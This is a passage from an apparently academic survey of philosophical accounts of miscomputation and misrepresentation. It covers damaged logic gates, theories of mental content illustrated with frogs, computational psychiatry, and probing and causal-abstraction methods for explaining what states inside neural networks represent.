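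Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo, another defender of the mechanistic account, appeal to neither content nor surroundings to determine what the device computes. Papayannopoulos and colleagues report that both think it performs the same basic computation all along, the one over three ranges. Coelho Mollo grants that deciding whether the device is an AND gate may require knowing about meaning or surroundings, but he denies that this is a question about which computation it performs. Dewhurst thinks the gate's physical structure determines its basic computation, while Coelho Mollo appeals to its functional organisation, which leaves out the physical details. Tucker prefers Coelho Mollo's version, which has the advantage that gates running on different voltages can perform the same computation. On either version, "AND" and "OR" no longer name computations, although engineers use them as if they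 did.

In 2018 Dewhurst proposed replacing proper functions with functions that are relative to a perspective, so that the person explaining a system decides what its function is. Coelho Mollo argues in *Against Computational Perspectivalism* that the varieties of this idea either reduce to existing accounts or give an implausible picture of computation. Shagrir reports that Coelho Mollo distinguishes depending on minds from depending on observers. A laptop's function depends on the people who designed it and use it, but someone who studies the laptop can't choose what that function is. If Coelho Mollo is right, the standard by which a gate counts as faulty can come from people's purposes and still be a matter of fact.

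### A gate that turns into another

Dewhurst's 2020 argument against miscomputation uses a simpler gate, which adds its two input voltages and outputs a high voltage if the sum is above a threshold. Suppose that 0 volts counts as 0, 5 volts counts as 1, and the threshold is 7.5 volts. Two high inputs add up to 10 volts, which is above the threshold, but a single high input gives only 5, so the gate computes AND. If wear lowers the threshold to 2.5 volts, a single high input is enough, and the gate computes OR. A circuit that adds two binary digits uses an AND gate to produce the carry digit. With the damaged gate in that position, 1 + 0 gives a 1 in its own column and also carries a 1, so the result is binary 11, which is 3, instead of 1.

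Most people would call this a miscomputation, as Dewhurst did in 2014. He later changed his mind, applying the same argument to damage as to design errors: a mechanism that understands no rules can only follow the one its structure embodies. When the threshold drops, the gate's structure changes and so does its rule, which the gate then follows correctly. Dewhurst accepts that the gate is a malfunctioning component but denies that it computes wrongly. A total breakdown is no counterexample, because the gate is no longer computing at all.

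Dewhurst considers it fairly harmless but misleading to reserve the word "miscomputation" for cases in which damage makes a part compute something other than what its designer wanted. This usage suggests that the gate had access to its designer's rule and failed to apply it. The broader usage seems worse to him because it groups together programming errors, manufacturing defects and worn-out parts, which each need their own diagnosis and remedy. He concedes that, on semantic accounts, some misrepresentations that result from damage might count as miscomputations.

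He applies the argument beyond gates. A computer virus either gives the machine new instructions, which it carries out correctly, or shuts it down. Alzheimer's disease may change how a brain computes without making it miscompute. He also suggests that some mental disorders resemble design errors more than breakdowns. His example, from the philosopher Justin Garson, is a child who becomes aggressive to cope with an abusive home and is later diagnosed with conduct disorder in a different environment. The child's brain may be working properly in a setting that does not suit it.

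The argument proves less than its conclusion suggests. If a gate's rule is whatever its structure makes it do, no gate could break its rule, and a healthy gate would be no more correct than a damaged one. Saying that the damaged gate follows its rule correctly would only repeat that it does what it does. The argument does show that any standard a gate can fail must come from outside the gate, but Dewhurst's main opponent accepts that.

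With two voltage ranges, an AND gate and an OR gate have the same abstract pattern, in which two inputs of one kind give an output of that kind and every other pair gives the opposite. That kind is the high voltage in the AND gate and the low voltage in the OR gate. Someone who regards the labels 0 and 1 as conventional, and who identifies computations without reference to voltages, therefore cannot tell from the gate alone that its computation has changed. They have to rely on something else, such as the rest of the circuit, in which 5 volts still counts as 1. Dewhurst can tell from the gate alone because he identifies computations by physical structure, which includes which voltage is which.

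### Narrow behaviour and wide norms

Tucker could agree with almost everything Dewhurst says about the damaged gate and still conclude that it miscomputes. Tucker compares miscomputing to misbehaving. When a child throws his broccoli across the room, we can say both what he is doing and what he should be doing, which is eating it.

Tucker looks only inside a system to determine what it computes. A system's computational structure is the complete mapping from possible inputs to outputs that its internal organisation supports, and this structure and the actual inputs together determine its behaviour. What the system should compute depends at least partly on outside sources of proper function, such as a designer's intentions. Tucker therefore individuates behaviour narrowly and norms widely. The gate with the lowered threshold computes OR because of its internal organisation, but it should compute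 AND because of the adder it belongs to. The theory also covers design errors. If the function a designer intends requires three voltage ranges and the device responds to only two, the device miscomputes from the start. The flawed Pentium also miscomputes by this standard, even though it works as Intel built it.

A norm can come from outside a device and still concern only what happens inside it. One of Tucker's examples is that when the input is above 5 volts, the output should be above 5 volts. This norm applies to the device only because of facts about a designer or a larger circuit. Norms of this kind also remove the difficulty about AND and OR, because they specify which input voltages should produce which output voltages.

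Tucker assumes, for simplicity, that a system always does what its structure disposes it to do, but outside conditions can prevent this. A fragile vase packed in Styrofoam does not break when dropped, even though it is still fragile. A burst of interference might likewise make an undamaged AND gate output 1 once when it should have output 0. The gate would still have the structure it should have, so there would be no mismatch under his simplified theory. Dewhurst's account also has trouble with this case. He divides breakdowns into those that stop a gate from computing and those that change its rule, and the interference seems to do neither, unless one says that the gate stopped computing for an instant.

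### Digits borrowed from healthy devices

Tucker's distinction between computing wrongly and not computing needs a test to tell the two apart. If two low inputs should give a low output, a broken device that outputs 9 volts still seems to be computing, but one that outputs nothing does not. Piccinini's remark that a miscomputation occurs whenever a computing mechanism malfunctions does not distinguish these two cases.

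In correspondence with Tucker, Piccinini suggested identifying what a broken device computes by using the digits of healthy devices of the same type. Suppose that in healthy devices anything up to 3 volts counts as 0 and anything above 5 volts counts as 1, and that the inputs (0,1) should give 1. A damaged device receives 2 volts and 7 volts and outputs 2 volts. By the healthy devices' digits, it has turned (0,1) into 0 instead of 1, so it has miscomputed.

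Now suppose the output is stuck at 2 volts. With inputs of 2 and 7 volts, the borrowed digits again give (0,1) → 0, but the output would have been 2 volts whatever the inputs were. On a mechanistic account, saying that a device computes means that its inputs help explain its outputs, and here they do not. Tucker concludes that a device with a stuck output computes nothing and so cannot miscompute. The same is true of a device whose inputs trigger outputs at random.

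The stuck device fits a constant function that returns 0 for every input, but this fit does not show that the device processes inputs. A piece of metal that is always at 2 volts fits the function just as well, whatever anyone calls its inputs. Tucker's verdict on a part also need not apply to the whole. A calculator whose last binary digit is stuck at 1 still computes because its other digits depend on the keys, even though the part that produces the last digit does not compute.

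One can keep the proposal despite this case by borrowing digits only for damaged devices whose inputs still affect their outputs systematically. Tucker objects to this version too, with the example of two devices of the same type. In this type, voltages up to 3 volts should count as 0, voltages above 5 should count as 1, and (1,1) should give 0. Both devices receive 6 volts on each of their two inputs and output 3 volts. The healthy device responds to voltages as it should, while the damaged one responds in one way to everything up to 6 volts and in another way to everything above 8.

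| | Healthy device | Damaged device |
|---|---|---|
| Voltages that count as 0 in its own operation | up to 3 V | up to 6 V |
| Voltages that count as 1 in its own operation | above 5 V | above 8 V |
| Inputs and output | 6 V, 6 V → 3 V | 6 V, 6 V → 3 V |
| Description with borrowed digits | (1,1) → 0 | (1,1) → 0 |
| Description with its own digits | (1,1) → 0 | (0,0) → 0 |

With borrowed digits, the two devices receive the same description. Tucker does not object to that in itself, since a faulty device and a sound one can do the same thing on a particular occasion. Tucker objects because (1,1) → 0 implies that the damaged device responds differently to 6 volts and to 3 volts, when its fault is that it does not. Tucker instead describes the device by the distinctions it does make. Both 6 volts and 3 volts fall in its lower range, so it has turned (0,0) into 0.

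On this description the damaged device miscomputes even though its output voltage is right. It would not count as miscomputing on this occasion under Piccinini's definition, which compares the output with the correct one. The fault would show up with other inputs. Suppose the devices should be NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Two inputs of 3 volts should then produce a high output. The damaged device responds to them as it does to two inputs of 6 volts, so its output is low again. Similarly, someone who adds 2 and 2 instead of multiplying them gets the right answer by the wrong operation, but will get the wrong answer with 2 and 3.

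Tucker still uses healthy devices to explain which norms apply to a damaged one. A calculator broken by a fall is still a calculator, and should be judged by the norms for calculators, because of its earlier condition or its resemblance to working calculators. But what it computes now depends only on its present internal organisation.

### A dilemma for accounts based on norms

In *The Challenge of Miscomputation*, Fresco and Shagrir (2026) argue that any account that treats computing as complying with a norm has trouble explaining miscomputation. The gate should behave as AND but behaves as OR. If its norm is to compute AND specifically, it does not comply, so it does not compute at all and therefore cannot miscompute. If its norm is to compute some function or other, it complies by computing OR, so it computes but does not miscompute.

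The plankton theory seems open to this argument. Fresco and colleagues hold that nothing computes outside a functional context, and that a plankton miscomputes when it swims upwards in the dark. If the function of its control system is to compute AND, swimming upwards in the dark is a failure to compute AND, and they need a further reason to call that failure a computation.

Dewhurst does not object to the conclusion that nothing computes wrongly. Tucker avoids the dilemma because, on his individualist theory, whether a system computes does not depend on norms. A drawback of the theory is that it implies a solar system computes some function, because its parts interact in a regular way. Fresco and colleagues count this against the theory. Tucker considers it a small drawback, because Piccinini must also say that a solar system would compute if a god or a very clever alien decided to use it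 for computing.

For readers who do object to this drawback, Tucker sketches a compromise called quasi-individualism. On this view, a system computes only if computing is one of its proper functions, and that depends on its history and surroundings. Which function it computes still depends only on its internal organisation. Tucker proposed the compromise eight years before the dilemma appeared, to exclude solar systems from the things that compute, but it also suggests an answer to the dilemma because it lets us separate a general norm, to compute, from a specific norm, to compute AND. Computing is one of the damaged gate's proper functions, and its organisation makes it compute OR. It therefore computes, but wrongly, because it should compute AND. Similarly, a bus driver who takes a wrong turning breaks a rule about the route but is still driving.

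The gate is subject to two norms: it should compute something, and it should compute AND. The second implies the first, so both apply even though the gate's designer wanted AND and probably never had a separate wish that it compute something.

A more serious question is how far the general norm explains why a system computes. The device stuck at 2 volts also has the function of computing but does not compute, so having the function is not enough. A system must also have the right internal organisation. Quasi-individualism therefore escapes the dilemma, which assumes that a system computes by complying with a norm. On Tucker's compromise, the norm only determines which systems are candidates, and a candidate computes if it has the right kind of organisation. Piccinini cannot simply adopt this answer, because he also holds that a gate's surroundings determine which function it computes.

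Shagrir's device with three voltage ranges also tests the claim that a system's internal organisation settles which function it computes. On Tucker's individualism, a system computes every function that its organisation allows. Tucker also suggests that a coarser grouping of voltages can be legitimate if its boundaries fall where the device's own responses change. By this reasoning, the device computes AND, OR and the three-digit function together. A healthy device used as an AND gate therefore meets its norm, even though its organisation also matches the three-digit function, which is not AND. If the next part of the circuit treats medium voltages as 1, the circuit will give wrong results because of how someone combined the two parts, and the gate will not have miscomputed.

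Tucker's theory also weakens the objection that causal accounts cannot explain miscomputation. If the norm comes from outside the system, a causal account can use it too. Chalmers could say that the damaged gate implements OR but that its designer wanted AND, which is all that Tucker's explanation requires.

Dewhurst would drop Piccinini's requirement that a theory explain miscomputation, and ask only that it make sense of the various things people call miscomputations. He allows that a mismatch between actual and proper function explains what people usually mean by the word, so he and Tucker can agree on every fact about the damaged gate. They disagree about whether a standard from outside the gate can be a standard for its computing. Tucker's comparison with behaviour gives some reason to think it can, since a child's table manners can be bad even though the rules of etiquette come from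 other people.

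## How theories of content explain error, from frogs to networks

A logic gate's standard of correctness comes from its designers or from the circuit they put it in. Animals have no designers, but they also seem to make mistakes. A frog catches flies by flicking its tongue at small, dark, moving objects, and it will snap at a small dark pellet just as readily. The same state of its visual system triggers the tongue in both cases. Most people would say that this state means something like "fly" and that the frog mistakes the pellet for one. But nobody gave the state that meaning, so if the frog is wrong, something in nature must make it wrong.

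On semantic accounts of computation, what a system computes depends on what its states represent, so whether it computes wrongly depends on that too. These accounts therefore need a way to determine what the states represent.

### The disjunction problem

The simplest theory of content appeals only to causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls it the crude causal theory. It holds that a state represents that a fly is present if and only if, whenever the state occurs, a fly has caused it. Pellets also cause the frog's state, so on this theory the state cannot mean "fly". At best it means "fly or pellet", which makes the frog right when the cause is a pellet. Anything else that triggers the state is added to its content in the same way, so the frog is never wrong. Philosophers follow Jerry Fodor in calling this the disjunction problem,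 because the theory assigns contents joined by "or" to states that should not have them.

One can describe the worn AND gate as failing to compute AND or as succeeding in computing OR, just as one can say that the frog's state falsely means "fly" or truly means "fly or pellet". Further observation does not settle which description is right, because each new mistake can be added to the description as another correct case. The full list of things that trigger the frog's state corresponds to the gate's actual function. Content has to be more like a proper function, because a state can be false only if it can occur when it should not.

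### Learning periods and dependent causes

Fred Dretske's first explanation of error, from 1981, was that a state's content depends only on what causes it while the animal is learning. On his strict definition, a state indicates a fly only if the probability of a fly, given the state and suitable background conditions, is one. If only flies triggered the state during learning, it means "fly", and a pellet that triggers it afterwards produces an error. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, objects that animals make mistakes while they learn and keep learning throughout their lives, so a period of perfect correlation hardly ever occurs. The theory fits frogs even less well, because they don't have to learn to snap at small dark things.

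Dretske later proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. This allows for error, because a fuel gauge still has the function of indicating how much fuel is left when its needle sticks. But it can be unclear which function a state has, as Dretske himself showed with the example of marine bacteria. Some that cannot tolerate oxygen contain tiny magnets, which draw them towards magnetic north and so down into oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. When this happens, the magnets are in error if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but they are working perfectly if it is to indicate local magnetic north. Natural selection favoured both, because the magnets indicated the sediment by indicating north. In the same way, the frog's state indicated flies by indicating small dark moving things.

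In 1986 Dretske concluded that only creatures able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing have states with a definite content. If an animal can learn to find flies by their buzz, their smell or any other sign, then its state does not represent a fixed list of signs, and "fly" is the better candidate. On this view, a frog that cannot learn in this way would not misrepresent the pellet. Dretske later stopped requiring this ability for all content, but even with learning, the ambiguity remains. Buckner imagines a bird whose state correlates in different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks. Simple learning from reward responds only to how well each of these correlates with being fed, and they all do to some extent.

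Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, relies on neither learning nor function. Suppose Joan sometimes believes there is a cat when she glimpses a small fox. Foxes have this effect on her only because cats do. If cats stopped producing the belief, foxes would stop too, but if she learned to recognise foxes, cats would still produce it. The fox connection depends on the cat connection and not the other way round, so the belief means "cat" and is an error when a fox causes it.

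The frog does not show the same pattern. If flies were pale and slow, they would no longer trigger the state, but dark moving pellets still would. Flies and pellets both trigger it because they are small, dark and moving, so the state represents small, dark, moving things, and the frog is right about the pellet. A more general weakness of the theory is that it does not explain the dependence itself. The obvious reason why foxes trigger Joan's state only because cats do is that she uses it to mean "cat", and a theory of content cannot assume that.

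### Frog food or a dark moving speck

Ruth Millikan looks at what the frog does with the state. On her theory, a representation stands between a producer, here the visual system, and a consumer, here the mechanisms that shoot out the tongue. Its content is what it had to correspond to in the past for the consumer to perform its function in the usual way. The tongue mechanisms have persisted because they got food into ancestral frogs, so the state's content is that there is frog food at that place and time. The content isn't light or an image on the retina, because neither feeds a frog. When a pellet triggers the state, the state is therefore false. The state could even have been false often in the past, provided that it was true often enough for frogs to benefit.

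Critics reply that an infected fly could kill a frog, as could a crow standing nearby, so the state should mean "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan answers that the visual system could have the function of producing states with that content only if it were sensitive to signs of infection and crows, which it is not. Paul Pietroski raises a different objection, using imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation gives them a brain state that responds to red and that they enjoy, so each morning they climb a hill to look at something red. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory the state means "no snorf here" and does not represent red at all, although a kimu would happily walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result because she thinks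 the properties a state represents need not be the ones that cause it. Otherwise, she argues, nothing could represent food as nutritious.

Karen Neander instead starts with the system that produces the representation. A visual system has the function of producing certain states in response to certain things, and each state represents whatever the system is supposed to be responding to when it produces that state. Selection can only have favoured sensitivities that ancestral frogs had. Their eyes responded to size, darkness and motion but not to nutritional value, so the state means roughly "something small, dark and moving". To avoid the conclusion that the state represents only light on the retina, Neander adds that the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the reverse.

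On this theory, the pellet causes no error. Error is still possible, because a frog with damage to its thalamus, a region deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. Neander defends the modest content by arguing that vision scientists explain how an animal detects surface features first and anything more useful to it afterwards.

Besides wording the frog's content differently, Neander and Millikan disagree about whether an unlucky environment can make a sound system wrong. When a healthy frog snaps at a pellet, Neander holds that its visual system did exactly what it should. Millikan holds that the frog's state is false, although no part of the frog has malfunctioned. Anyone who wants to use content to explain miscomputation has to choose between these views.

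Nicholas Shea's theory combines the two approaches. It ascribes content to systems with task functions. A task function is an outcome that a system produces robustly, in response to various inputs and in various conditions, and that a process such as natural selection or learning has stabilised. The system's internal states must also stand in a relation to the world that the system can use, such as a correlation. These states represent the conditions whose correlation with them explains how the system performs its task. In the frog, the outcome that selection stabilised is catching food. A correlation with food explains that success more directly than a correlation with dark specks, so the theory seems to favour Millikan's answer.

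Buckner bases content on the future rather than the past. Many animals predict what they will perceive next, compare the prediction with what happens, and adjust themselves when it fails. On his theory, a representation's content is whatever this process tends to make it track better over time. If a bird pecks at a pellet, finds it inedible and afterwards pecks at fewer pellets, its representation is coming to track prey rather than dark specks, even if it never does so perfectly. The bird's own corrections show that the first peck was a mistake. Frogs can do little of this correction, and Buckner thinks that modest, appearance-like contents suit such animals best. He accepts that different kinds of learning may support different kinds of content.

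### A frog with no past

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a creature physically identical to a human being. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes philosophers who are certain that this creature's states would have content, and who reject any theory that denies it. If a frog were assembled in the same way and snapped at a pellet, nothing would have selected or trained its visual system. On Millikan's and Neander's theories, the system would therefore have no function yet, its states would represent nothing, and the snap would not be a mistake. Dretske's theory has the same consequence.

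Shea's theory is less strict, because an outcome can become stabilised by helping to keep the individual alive. The swamp frog's states would have no content at first but would acquire some after a few meals. In its basic form, Fodor's theory depends only on what would now cause what, so the swamp frog's state would mean the same as an ordinary frog's. Buckner's theory also requires no past, but the animal must be able to learn from failed predictions, so a swamp bird would be more likely to have content than a swamp frog.

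Philosophers who find the history-based verdict absurd usually rely on how lifelike the creature is. The verdict seems less absurd for a calculator assembled by lightning. Given 7 and 5, the calculator would output 12, and Tucker could say from its internal organisation alone what it computes, but nothing would yet make 12 the answer it ought to give.

None of these theories has won general agreement. Commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan doubts that informational or teleological theories can pick out content as definite as we take mental content to be. Chalmers, in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, finds that none of the main approaches gives a remotely plausible account of all mental states. An account of computing may not need to cover all of them. Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, notes that Neander restricts her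 theory to low-level cognition that does not involve concepts, which includes a frog's snap.

### From misrepresentation to miscomputation

Suppose that, according to some theory of content, a calculator's states represent numbers. If states that represent 7 and 5 lead to one that represents 13 as their sum, the output misrepresents the sum, and this can count as a miscomputation on a semantic account. On such an account, a till that adds up a mistyped price does not miscompute, because its output is the correct sum of the numbers its inputs represent, even though one input misrepresents the price. A semantic account should therefore define miscomputation by the relation between the contents of inputs and outputs, not by whether each of them is true of the world.

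In *(Mis)computation in Computational Psychiatry*, Colombo argues that a system miscomputes if what it does violates what it ought to do, where the contents that scientists justifiably ascribe to its states determine both what it does and what it ought to do. He argues that computational psychiatry needs this definition because its researchers model the brain as a system that solves tasks by following rules, and they try to trace mental illness to "aberrant" computations.

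His main case is a 2014 brain-imaging study of schizophrenia by Florian Schlagenhauf and colleagues. Patients and healthy volunteers chose between options that brought uncertain rewards, and now and then the better option became the worse one. The researchers modelled how people learn from such rewards with a quantity called the prediction error:

δ(t) = r(t) + V(t+1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, V(t) is the value expected at that time, and V(t+1) is the value expected next. A positive δ means things went better than expected, so the learner should raise its estimate. Activity in dopamine neurons seems to encode δ.

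Some patients' choices, like those of the healthy volunteers, fitted a model that tracks which option is currently better. Other patients' choices fitted a simpler model that only updates the value of each option. Both groups of patients had a weaker prediction error signal than the volunteers in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward.

Colombo asks what makes the weaker signal a miscomputation, and rejects three answers. A difference in brain activity is not enough, since such differences need not indicate illness. The use of a different type of computation cannot be the explanation either, because some of the patients used the same type as the volunteers. He also denies that the signal is a misrepresentation. Suppose that a patient expects nothing and receives a reward of 1, but is only half as sensitive to rewards as other people, so the reward counts as 0.5. The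 error signal is then 0.5, which correctly represents the gap between the reward as it counts for this patient and what the patient expected. The patient's estimate changes accordingly. The problem is that it rises too little, so the patient learns slowly.

The signal is therefore an error because it violates a specification, not because it is false. Researchers specify what a reward-learning system should do in a given task, partly from simulations of how well each method could perform, and they identify the system by what its signals represent. Colombo argues that the mechanistic account cannot supply this standard because it relies on biological function, and too little is known about how the dopamine system evolved. Psychiatrists call the signal aberrant without knowing that evolutionary history.

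This argument moves quickly from what researchers know to what makes their claims true. Doctors could tell that a heart was failing long before anyone had a theory of natural selection, but the heart's function may still depend on selection. Colombo grants that describing a task by its content does not logically require identifying the system by its content too. His case shows that working scientists use a content-laden standard, but not that the standard has no biological function underlying it.

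Dewhurst replies that many of the psychiatric examples are mismatches between a brain and its environment, as with the child whose aggression suited an abusive home. That is plausible for slow learning too. Someone who adjusts slowly does badly when rewards reverse, but may do well when they merely fluctuate around a steady average. Colombo partly anticipates this by allowing that a computation can be optimal in one task and still count as a symptom because it impairs performance in others. But then whether it counts as a symptom depends on which tasks matter to the person, and the content of the signal does not determine that. The frog case is similar, since one can blame the error on either the frog's visual system or the presence of pellets in its pond.

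### What a state inside a network must do to represent

Machine learning researchers call almost any pattern of activations inside a network a representation. They also use "feature" both for something inside the network and for what it stands for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) trace this ambiguity to a failure to separate vehicle from content. If every activation represents something simply because it lies between input and output, saying that a network misrepresented its input explains nothing.

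Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three testable conditions for representation. The activations at some point in a network represent a property of its inputs if they carry information about the property, if the network uses that information to perform its task, and if they could misrepresent the property. Harding's example is BERT, a language model from Google, further trained to label sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Suppose it labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. Checking this requires knowing what it would mean for BERT to represent a word's part of speech.

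For the information condition, Harding uses a probe, a small separate classifier that someone trains to predict a property from the network's activations. A probe that succeeds on new sentences shows that the information is there. The measure of information is the drop in uncertainty about the property Z once one knows the activations h:

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

If nouns and verbs are equally common, the initial uncertainty H(Z) is one bit. The probe's expected loss, measured in bits, cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty, H(Z|h). So if a probe has an expected loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about whether a word is a noun or a verb.

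A successful probe doesn't show what the network does with the information. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) warns that it is far from obvious what one may conclude from such a probe. To test whether the network uses the information, Harding would change the activations so that they carry less information about the property and see whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so the change should reduce what every successful and plausible probe can extract. It should also leave the results of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Otherwise, erasing information about whether a noun is singular might also disrupt the network's analysis of the whole sentence, and one might wrongly attribute the worse output to the loss of that information.

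The output also has to get worse in the right way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Removing the information about singular and plural should make the two verbs about equally likely. A switch to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might be worse for the task, but it would not show that the model had been using that information.

To test for misrepresentation, Harding reverses the procedure. The experimenter moves the activations towards the true value of the property, again leaving everything else alone, and checks whether the output improves. If BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb when it was a noun, pushing the relevant activations towards "noun" should make it more likely to label the sentence grammatical. If the activations carry no information about parts of speech, BERT has no representation of them to correct, which is different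 from misrepresenting them.

These tests cannot be carried out perfectly, since no one can train every probe or control for every property. Harding treats them as ideals that real experiments approach more or less closely. When two properties almost always occur together, an intervention may be unable to change one without the other, and she allows that it may then be indeterminate which of them the network represents. The same problem arises over whether the frog represents food or dark specks. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, have begun to take up the three conditions, for example in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025).

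### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps something close to the first two conditions and drops the third. On this account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman treats these conditions as jointly sufficient but leaves open whether they are all necessary.

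Harding wants an account of misrepresentation to explain a network's failures, just as correct representation helps explain its successes. Yetman responds with the example of a map of Toronto. Someone who reads an accurate map with the compass pointing the wrong way will reliably get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways can rely on a map that shows only the highways correctly and gets everything else wrong. Whether a representation leads to success depends on the procedure that uses it, so neither correct nor incorrect representation explains success or failure on its own. Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task, whereas a map helps with any journey across the city.

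The map examples are convincing about explanation, but they don't show that a representation could be incapable of error. The map with the wrong side streets is mistaken about those streets even if the mistake never affects a driver. Yetman's only example of a state that cannot be wrong is knowledge, since nobody can know something false. But the belief involved in knowing something could have been false and still have represented the same thing.

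Without the third condition, the disjunction problem also returns. The frog's state carries information about both flies and small dark moving things, and it enables robust behaviour related to both. On Yetman's conditions it therefore represents both, and nothing makes the frog's response to a pellet an error. This matters for deciding whether a network got something wrong, though it may not matter for Yetman's main question, which is whether language models work by representing things or by looking up memorised answers.

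The interventions in Harding's tests can locate the state that led to a bad output, but they cannot show that the output was bad. "True value" and "better output" presuppose a task and a measure of success, and Harding stipulates both. She notes that an error may arise because the earlier layers went wrong or because the inputs differ from those the network was trained on, and that followers of Neander would usually deny that unfavorable surroundings produce misrepresentation.

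### Training as a source of function

If the standard for error should not depend on what an investigator stipulates, training is its natural source. In the theories of Millikan, Dretske and Shea, learning can give functions to the states of animals. Harding extends Shea's theory to networks and observes that functions are easier to specify in networks than in biology, because engineers write down the quantity that training minimises. According to Harding, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that later stages of training can give language models tasks that involve the world beyond text, so that the models' internal states can be about that world.

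One objection is that training does not select anything. Natural selection keeps some variants and eliminates others, whereas the usual training procedure adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the loss. The philosopher Justin Garson proposes a looser notion of selection, in which parts need only persist at different rates and need not reproduce. A defender could extend this to weight changes, since those that lower the loss tend to persist and those that raise it tend to be undone. The objection hardly applies to Shea's theory, because learning stabilises outcomes whether or not it resembles selection.

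Harding raises a harder problem for language models, which are trained in several stages with different aims, first to predict text and then, for example, to produce answers that people prefer. If a state served the first aim and now hinders the second, it is unclear which aim determines the state's function. Models also learn tasks they were not trained for from examples in a prompt, and it is unclear whether this kind of learning stabilises anything. The problem is much smaller for a network trained with one loss on one task, such as judging whether two inputs are the same.

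A further difficulty is that the loss is computed from outputs, not internal states. The function of the whole network may be to predict the next word, but its parts need not share that function, just as not every organ has the function of reproducing. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make a related point against critics who infer from a model's training goal that it cannot track truth. A model might track truth as a means of predicting text. If so, a state could have the function of representing truth because doing so helped lower the loss, much as the frog's state helped it get food. Researchers would have to establish this for each state by showing what that state contributed during training.

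History-based functions also raise the swamp problem again. If a random number generator happened to produce the weights of a trained network, the result would behave identically, but nothing in it would have a function. Ordinary copies of a trained network are less of a problem because they inherit their weights from it. Buckner's theory faces a different difficulty, since a network corrects its errors during training, but once its weights are fixed, it has no such process to give its states their content.

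Even when training gives a network a function, it may not settle which function. The training pairs for the one-unit network fitted both addition and "double the first number and subtract two". Training rewarded both rules equally, so nothing in the network's history makes 12, the second rule's answer, a mistake for 7 + 4. The engineers who wanted an adder can call 12 a mistake, but only by the standard of their own intention.

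## A network that judges sameness, and how well an algorithm must fit it

We can tell whether a network's output is wrong by comparing it with the answer we wanted. To say that a state inside the network is wrong, we also need an account of what that state does, and more than one account may fit. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) study this problem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, using networks whose only task is to judge whether things are the same.

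### The task and a circuit that solves it

The psychologist David Premack described a version of the task in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the same relation holds within each pair. The answer is yes if the pairs are two diamonds and two smiling faces, because the objects match in both pairs. It is also yes if one pair is a diamond and a circle and the other is a smiling face and a frowning one, because the objects match in neither pair. It is no if one pair is two diamonds and the other is a smiling face and a frowning one, because only the diamonds match.

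Psychologists have used the task to test for abstract thought, since the subject must compare relations as well as objects. Geiger and colleagues report that humans and chimpanzees succeed, but pigeons and other primates have not. Children as young as two can do it with the help of symbols. Some researchers concluded that the task requires a mind that manipulates symbols, and that neural networks would fail on objects absent from their training data.

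A circuit of three XNOR gates solves the task. An XNOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ. Let A₁ and A₂ stand for the two shapes and A₃ and A₄ for the two faces, each coded as 0 or 1. One gate compares A₁ with A₂ and outputs B₁, another compares A₃ with A₄ and outputs B₂, and the last compares B₁ with B₂ and outputs the answer, C. On the input (1, 0, 0, 1), the two shapes differ and so do the two faces, so B₁ and B₂ are both 0, and C is 1.

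Other procedures give the same answers. A procedure could judge only the shapes separately and settle everything else in a single step, or it could remember the first shape until the end. A child or a network that always answers correctly might be using any of these, so its answers alone do not show that anything inside it corresponds to B₂.

### Causal models and causal abstraction

To find out, Geiger and colleagues treat both the circuit and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of others. Running the model means fixing the inputs and applying the rules in order. An intervention overrides a variable's rule and holds the variable at a chosen value. On the input (1, 0, 0, 1), the circuit outputs 1, but holding B₂ at 1 makes it output 0. In a neural network, the variables are the inputs and activations, and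 the weights help define the rules.

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed model L, such as a network, and a simpler model H, such as the circuit. It requires two translations. One, τ, turns a complete state of L into a state of H, and the other, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. H abstracts L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result (the left side) must give the same outcome as translating the intervention and running the circuit (the right side). Like Chalmers's conditions on implementation, this requirement covers what would happen as well as what does happen. In the simplest case, called constructive abstraction, each variable of H corresponds to its own group of units in L, and each unit belongs to at most one group.

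Experimenters need realistic values to set the units to, and they usually take them from another run. In an interchange intervention, they give the network a base input but replace the activations of one group of units with those the group has on a different input, the source. They make the matching change in the algorithm and check whether the outputs agree. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling, Zur and colleagues, 2025) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, this is just the ordinary rate of agreement between outputs.

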